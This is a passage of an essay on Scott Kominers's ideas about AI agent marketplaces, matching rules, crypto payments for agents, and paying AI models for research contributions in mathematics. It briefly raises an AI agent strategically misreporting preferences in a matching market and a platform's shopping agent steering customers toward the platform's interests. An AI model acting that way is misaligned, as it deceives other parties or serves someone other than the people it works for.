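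The sports boom has supplied many of the casual traders that Tabarrok thought a market needs. Gouker (2026) reports in *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* that New York City Council investigators found disproportionate net losses among young users, and among individuals compared with institutions. But the money casual bettors lose on football rewards professionals only for forecasting football.

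### *TheCoordinate* and stable matching

Kominers discussed markets for AI agents in March 2026 on a podcast about AI and crypto. Soubhik Deb and Sreeram Kannan recorded about three hours of conversation and split it into two parts. Part 1 came out on 12 March and runs for 64 minutes, according to Deb in *TheCoordinate*. In May, the show's Apple listing had a description of Part 1 but no transcript, and it did not include Part 2. According to the description, the episode covers why prices alone are often not enough, the system that matches new doctors to hospitals, privacy, and how crypto and AI could transform buying and selling by AI agents. The description does not give Kominers's reasoning.

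Suppose Ana and Ben are getting married on the same Saturday, and each has an AI agent looking for a photographer. Two photographers are available, Lee and Moss, and both charge $1,000. Lee would rather work for Ben, whose venue is near her home, and Moss would rather work for Ana.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent | Lee | Moss |
| Ben's agent | Lee | Moss |
| Lee | Ben | Ana |
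| Moss | Ana | Ben |

With posted prices, the faster agent gets Lee. If Ana's agent is faster, Ben has to take Moss, even though he and Lee prefer each other. Economists call this match unstable because Ben and Lee have a reason to cancel their bookings and make a deal with each other.

A procedure called deferred acceptance avoids the problem because its outcome doesn't depend on which agent is faster. Both agents first apply to Lee, who provisionally keeps Ben and turns Ana down. Ana's agent then applies to Moss, who accepts. Ana would still prefer Lee, but Lee prefers Ben, so no buyer and seller would both gain by leaving their partners for each other.

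Lee could raise her price instead, but Ana might be the one willing to pay more. Lee could also offer Ben a discount, and AI agents may make individual bargaining easy. The case for a matching rule is therefore strongest where prices are fixed or people object to using them, as with school places and donated kidneys.

The rule can also favor one side. Suppose Ben prefers Moss and everything else stays the same. Whichever side's agents apply, both people on that side get their first choice. Both results are stable, so a platform that decides which side applies also decides which side to favor. When the buyers' agents apply, Lee can gain by falsely refusing Ana. Ana's agent then goes to Moss, who drops Ben, and Ben's agent goes to Lee. An AI agent working for Lee might discover this strategy.

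Matching rules like this need every participant to rank the alternatives, which is tedious when there are thousands. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) say this is why most matching platforms use simple recommendations instead, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics paper on markets with AI agents. They expect agents to work out rankings from conversation and behavior, for example by noticing that a home buyer keeps choosing houses near parks. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* reported that AI-assisted questioning produced better matches than a standard form in a simulated market with six attributes. Agents could also protect privacy. A job seeker may be afraid to ask about maternity leave, but if every applicant's agent asks every permitted question, the question reveals nothing about her.

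### The conversations with Roth and Milgrom

Kominers returned to matching and auctions in July 2026, in two episodes of a16z crypto's series *First Principles*. Tim Roughgarden, the firm's head of research, hosted both. The first guest was Alvin Roth, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on market design and once taught Kominers. The episode notes for *Why markets fail* cover the doctors' match, New York school admissions and kidney exchange, but do not mention AI. They present Kominers as a participant but do not attribute any particular argument to him.

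The second guest, Paul Milgrom, is a Nobel laureate known for auction theory. Kominers introduced him in a segment of about three minutes, according to the notes from a16z crypto. The conversation included the Glosten-Milgrom model, which formalizes Tabarrok's shark problem. In the model, a dealer who may be facing a better-informed trader protects himself by charging buyers more and paying sellers less. The closest the conversation came to AI was a segment of under two minutes, near the end, on futures markets for compute, the processing power that AI systems need. The notes do not indicate who raised the topic. Both episodes therefore cover the foundations of Kominers's field more than his views on AI.

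### Do agents need new market rules?

Shahidi and colleagues begin with the economist Ronald Coase's idea that the cost of using markets shapes how people organize business. It takes people time to find a supplier, negotiate, and check that the supplier delivers. An AI agent can do much of this cheaply, so people can compare more sellers and attempt deals that were not worth the trouble before.

Agents also cause congestion by making it easy to apply for jobs. Suppose 100 people are looking for work and 100 employers have one job each. If everyone applies for five jobs, each employer receives five applications on average and can read them in half an hour at six minutes each. If everyone's agent applies for all 100, each employer needs ten hours, and there are still only 100 jobs. Each applicant is right to use an agent, because those who don't will fall behind, but hiring gets worse when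 everyone uses one.

Employers can save time by having AI read the applications, but an application that takes no effort to send no longer shows that the applicant wants the job. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with fees and limits, and they point to a feature from the internet company Cloudflare that lets websites charge AI agents for access. Kominers's idea of limiting LinkedIn endorsements to one a week is based on the same reasoning.

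Their argument supports the claim that agent markets need rules, but many of the rules are not new. Roth's episode has segments on congestion and on signals that job candidates send to employers, both of which concerned economists long before AI agents. More markets may now need such rules, and more could run a proper matching system.

Who controls the agent may matter as much as the rules. A shopping platform's agent may steer customers to serve the platform's interests, while the platform may block agents that customers bring themselves. Easier search also does not guarantee low prices. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, which largely didn't happen, and they warn that firms may make prices harder to compare. They leave the overall effect on welfare to future research. In his published discussion, *Economists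 can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild calls the paper a "rich and ambitious agenda", which is fair because it proposes far more than it measures.

### Do agents need crypto to pay?

An agent market can have excellent rules and still settle every purchase by card, so using crypto for payments needs a separate justification. The case is strongest for very small payments. EigenCloud's *Agentic Commerce Arrived. Verifiability Turns It Into an Economy* (2026) reports that by April 2026, software had made 165 million payments, worth about $50 million in total, through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for an online service as it requests it. The average payment was about 30 cents, so a card processor that charged a fixed fee of 30 cents would take all of it. EigenCloud also backs *TheCoordinate* and promotes its own technology for verifying agents, so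 it has an interest in the market looking large.

Crypto also lets an agent pay an unfamiliar seller in another country without either of them opening an account with the other. Kominers's argument about the $5 Derby bet applies here, because no bank will draw up a contract for a purchase of a few cents. Some payment companies expect demand for such payments. Tempo, a blockchain for stablecoins (tokens that hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar), focused its launch on a payment protocol for machines, according to an interview on Bankless.

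But sellers can avoid most card fees by combining small charges into one bill. A weather service could let an agent make 10,000 requests at a tenth of a cent each and bill the agent's owner $10 at the end of the month. This works whenever the agent uses the same service repeatedly, or buys through a middleman that does. For larger purchases, such as flights, a fixed fee hardly matters, and the buyer may want the right to dispute a charge if the agent makes a mistake, whereas a completed blockchain payment is usually final.

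Established companies are also working on agentic commerce, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon, according to MIT IDE's *how ai agents for commerce could shape future markets*. One problem they face is that an agent may not complete the same task the same way twice. Another is that checkouts designed for people are not enough, as Stripe's *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce* acknowledges. OpenAI and Stripe scaled back their Instant Checkout after five months, while a rival from Google and Shopify gained ground, according to Nate's Newsletter's *agentic commerce protocol war*. The newsletter also stresses that authorization is separate from payment. A merchant needs evidence that the agent's owner allowed the purchase, and a stablecoin transfer proves only that the agent had access to the money.

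Much of the dispute comes from treating two kinds of commerce as one. Dechamps Otamendi (2026), in *Two Economies, Not One*, distinguishes agents that spend from a person's card from agents that own digital wallets and trade with each other. Cards and bank payments can serve the first group, which includes most of the shopping people are likely to delegate. The case for crypto is stronger for the second, because software can hold a wallet key but cannot open a bank account in its own name. Even then, a company can open the account and give its agent a spending limit, which also means the merchant can sue the company if there is a dispute.

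## AI as a research assistant and payment for its contributions

Kominers has also argued that crypto could help pay AI models for their part in research. He makes the argument at the end of a short forecast in a16z crypto's late-2025 list of 17 ideas for the coming year. a16z crypto republished the forecast with light edits in *AI in 2026* (2026). He does not seem to have made the argument a theme of his talks. Neither Deb's description of the *TheCoordinate* episode nor a16z crypto's notes for the conversation with Alvin Roth mention the forecast.

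Kominers wrote that in January 2025 he had trouble getting consumer AI models to understand how he works, but that by November he could give them abstract instructions, as he would a doctoral student, and they "sometimes returned novel and correctly executed answers." He did not name the models, describe the questions, or say how often this happened. He also pointed to models that solve problems from the Putnam, a very hard university mathematics contest. Those problems already have known answers, though, while a researcher has to find out whether a new answer is right.

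### Why wrong answers might be useful

Kominers predicted that AI would reward a "polymath research style", in which people guess at connections between ideas and build quickly on tentative answers. He also expected some wrong answers to be useful, writing that a model given more freedom may produce nonsense but can occasionally lead to a discovery.

He did not explain why the rewards would change, but a possible economic reason is that AI makes more unlikely ideas worth testing. Suppose a guess that links two fields has a 2% chance of being right, and would be worth 50 weeks of ordinary work if it were. On average it is worth one week, so a researcher should drop it if testing takes three weeks, but try it if AI cuts the test to a day. People who have many such guesses would then gain an advantage over people who are good at working through one.

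This holds only if AI makes both guessing and testing easy. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats validation as the most urgent problem that research agents create.

Kominers added, jokingly, that a wrong answer can point in the right direction "at least under some topology". A topology is a mathematical structure that defines which points count as close to each other. Mathematicians can define one in which every point is close to every other, which would make every wrong answer close to the truth. Kominers did not offer a way to tell which wrong answers are worth following, which a researcher would need.

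### How an error can survive every check

Kominers described a workflow he calls "agent-wrapping-agent", in which layers of models evaluate and combine the output of earlier models. He said he had used it to write papers but gave no example.

Suppose a researcher is studying AI agents that pair up to share computers. She knows that deferred acceptance always finds a stable match between couples and photographers. She conjectures that any even number of agents can also form stable pairs, so that no two agents would rather leave their partners for each other. The conjecture is false, as four agents are enough to show:

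| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | D |
| B | C | A | D |
| C | A | B | D |
| D | Any | Any | Any |

Someone has to pair with D. If C does, A and B are together. But B prefers C to A, and C prefers anyone to D, so B and C leave their partners. The same thing happens if A or B pairs with D.

The false conjecture could still get through the whole workflow:

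1. The first model proposes a proof. It splits the agents into two halves and has one half apply to the other. It overlooks that two agents in the same half may prefer each other.
2. A second model tests the claim on random examples. Only 1 in 27 groups of four with random rankings lacks a stable pairing, so ten tests have about a 69% chance of finding nothing wrong. A hundred tests would almost certainly expose the error, unless this model also splits the agents into halves. Then no number of tests would.
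3. A third model reads the proof and confirms, correctly, that deferred acceptance gives a stable match between the two halves. It does not notice that the conjecture was about something else.
4. A fourth model combines the two favorable reports and treats them as independent confirmation.
5. The researcher reads a confident summary and accepts it.

Extra layers of checking help much less when the models share a blind spot. Two checkers that each miss one error in five will both miss only one in 25 if their mistakes are independent, but one in five if they always miss the same errors. In *No. 036* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, Torres (2026) summarizes a case from a protein design competition. Yue Shen's team divided the work among coordinator, executor and reviewer agents, and found that a separate reviewer helped but could not guarantee correct results because the agents shared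 assumptions. Using models from different companies should reduce the problem, though those models may have learned from the same textbooks.

That leaves the researcher as the last safeguard, but Kominers's polymath may be poorly suited to that role, since someone who links two fields probably knows one of them less well. A final reading may also come too late. In the example, the researcher needed to question the split into halves at the start. Zhang (2026), who describes a research system with 18 phases and 53 quality gates, argues that every stage of research contains some work that people can delegate and some that they cannot. Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) built *pAI/MSc* to turn a hypothesis into a draft paper. Their system is more modest than the one Kominers forecasts, because people still supply the hypothesis.

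The false conjecture could help the researcher, but only once she knew it was false. From the counterexample, she might see that the trouble comes from letting anyone pair with anyone, and decide that half of the agents should lend computers and the other half borrow them. A stable match would then always exist. Kominers seems to have this sort of productive mistake in mind.

### What AI proved in 2026

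Kominers's comparison of AI with a doctoral student was soon out of date. According to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, an OpenAI model, Sol Ultra, proved the cycle double cover conjecture with 64 agents that could explore different strategies in parallel. The conjecture states that if no two parts of a network are held together by only a single link, the network has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice.

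In September, OpenAI ran 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that a solution can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, as Torres (2026) reports in *No. 025*. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Then in November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. He published four pages of text and 17 million lines of Lean, according to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*

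These results more than confirm what Kominers said about capability, at least in mathematics, but they provide much less evidence about his preferred style of research. People had posed all three problems long before, so nobody needed AI to help guess a new link between fields. Lean also rejects wrong answers, whereas Kominers wants researchers to learn from them. The 10,000 agents presumably tried many wrong approaches, but that does not show that any of them led to the proof.

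Lean might not have caught the error about sharing computers either. It checks a proof of the statement as written in Lean, which may differ from the statement in the paper. Torres reports such a gap in an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication. People may also learn little from a correct proof. Mathematicians have started a project to extract a readable argument from a computer-checked proof that nobody yet understands.

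Economists have no tool like Lean to check whether a model describes the world well. The Bendheim Center looked to mathematics for evidence of AI creativity because judgments of economic models are subjective. Economics, Kominers's field, may therefore be harder for AI to transform than these results suggest.

### Has the style of research changed?

Supporting the prediction about polymaths would require evidence that people who link distant fields now gain more from AI than specialists who use the same tools. Supporting the prediction about useful errors would require a record of how often researchers followed wrong answers and where those answers led. Figures on AI usage provide neither. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) reports that the share was 4% in April and that 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some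 of the increase may reflect greater willingness to admit using AI.

Some early evidence points against the idea that models will find the surprising links themselves. Zampa (2026) found that autonomous research agents do better on topics that the literature covers densely, with no comparable pattern in human papers. The literature on links between distant fields is likely to be thin. In a twelve-week study that Torres summarizes, 936 agents in 35 human-operated labs produced 936 studies. Raters who did not know which studies came from agents scored the agents' studies above recent human preprints on rigor, but below them on novelty and significance.

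If agents are rigorous but unoriginal, people who supply original conjectures should become more valuable, which fits Kominers's first prediction. His second prediction fits less well, because a model allowed to explore freely would mostly return to familiar ideas.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect mathematics to move away from an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication records. They want hiring to depend more on talks, discussion and oral examination. That system would favor polymaths with good judgment over people who extrapolate quickly from answers they cannot explain.

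The Mathathon, a student contest at Caltech, shows how much work can remain after the first ideas. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the organizers originally planned for 100 teams to work on open problems with AI, but switched to finding new proofs of old results after thousands of people signed a letter of protest. Participants would have 40 hours for the problems, and some teams would then spend two months revising and writing up their work with mentors.

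### What a contribution is worth

Kominers concluded that groups of research agents will need better interoperability and a way to "recognize and properly compensate each model's contribution". He said crypto could help with both but did not explain how. The models in the computer-sharing example can already work together because each can read what the others write. Kominers was already using this method for his own papers when he wrote the forecast.

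Developers also already charge for their models, either by subscription or by the amount of text processed. Kominers seems to want payment that reflects what each model contributed. That could matter to a small developer that earns a fraction of a cent when its specialized checker finds a fatal counterexample in three lines.

Suppose the researcher offers $90 for a reliable answer. She needs the model that proposes and at least one of two checkers, and either checker could have done the job. A ledger could record every message they sent, and three reasonable rules would still divide the money differently:

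| Rule | Proposer | Each checker |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $30 | $30 |
| What the group would lose without that model | $90 | $0 |
| Shapley value | $60 | $15 |

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, pays each model the amount it adds when it joins the group, averaged over all six orders in which the three models could join. The proposer completes a working team in four of the six orders, and each checker does so in one. Equal shares are simpler but easier to exploit, because a developer who entered a second copy of its checker would raise its total from $30 to $45.

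Once the parties agree on a rule, a program on a blockchain can hold the $90 and pay it out, as Kominers suggested for prediction markets. This would work best for proofs in Lean, because anyone could rerun the check and expose a false report. It would be most useful when the developers do not know or trust each other. But a trusted institution can offer a prize without a blockchain, as the Clay Mathematics Institute did when it offered $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis.

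Torres describes MoltJournal, a preprint server where AI agents earn the right to publish by reviewing other papers, provided an editor considers the reviews adequate. Anyone can download the record of these decisions, but making them still requires the editor's judgment.

### The dispute over authorship

In late October, mathematicians still had no consensus on who should receive credit or on disclosure, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 031*, although researchers were publishing their positions faster than institutions could respond. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, calls for action on the challenges that AI creates for mathematical research. A payment system could not record contributors until there was agreement on who counts as one. Paying a model would, in practice, mean paying whoever runs it.

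The Navier-Stokes proof led to a more personal dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI proposed that Buckmaster write up the result as sole author and leave out Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Torres, who summarizes Buckmaster's statement, also describes a question about whether private sessions with OpenAI's coding tool influenced the proof. Two other mathematicians, Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun, believe an OpenAI model drew on their ChatGPT conversations when it solved a different problem.

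If Thom and Kun had registered a hash of each conversation on a blockchain, they could prove that they had the ideas by a certain date, but not that OpenAI had trained a model on them, because the evidence for that would be in OpenAI's records. Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley and TU Berlin, similarly said that Lean can establish that a proof is correct but not that the process of discovery was fair.

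Models can also use published work without crediting it. According to the Bendheim Center, people claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had only found existing solutions. In the same 2026 list as Kominers's forecast, his colleague Liz Harkavy proposed automatic payments to everyone whose information helps an agent complete a task. That would address this problem more directly than paying the models, but it depends on tracing the sources, which failed with the Erdős problems.

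Better disclosure would help. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed accounts of AI use, and he begins the essay with his own. He used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples, check facts, recall words and help with the bibliography, and wrote all the text himself. His account is unusually clear, but it doesn't show what share of the essay's value came from the model.

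In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes crediting people only for what standard AI tools could not reproduce. The same paper would then earn its author less credit each time the tools improved. Guo also thinks public disclosures should normally describe what the tools did without advertising a particular product, whereas Kominers's proposal requires a record of which model did what.

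Mathematicians also disagree about what is worth rewarding. András Juhász argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that 25 Fields medalists see a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics. They object to companies treating famous problems as benchmarks. Paying models for each problem they solve would give companies more incentive to do so.
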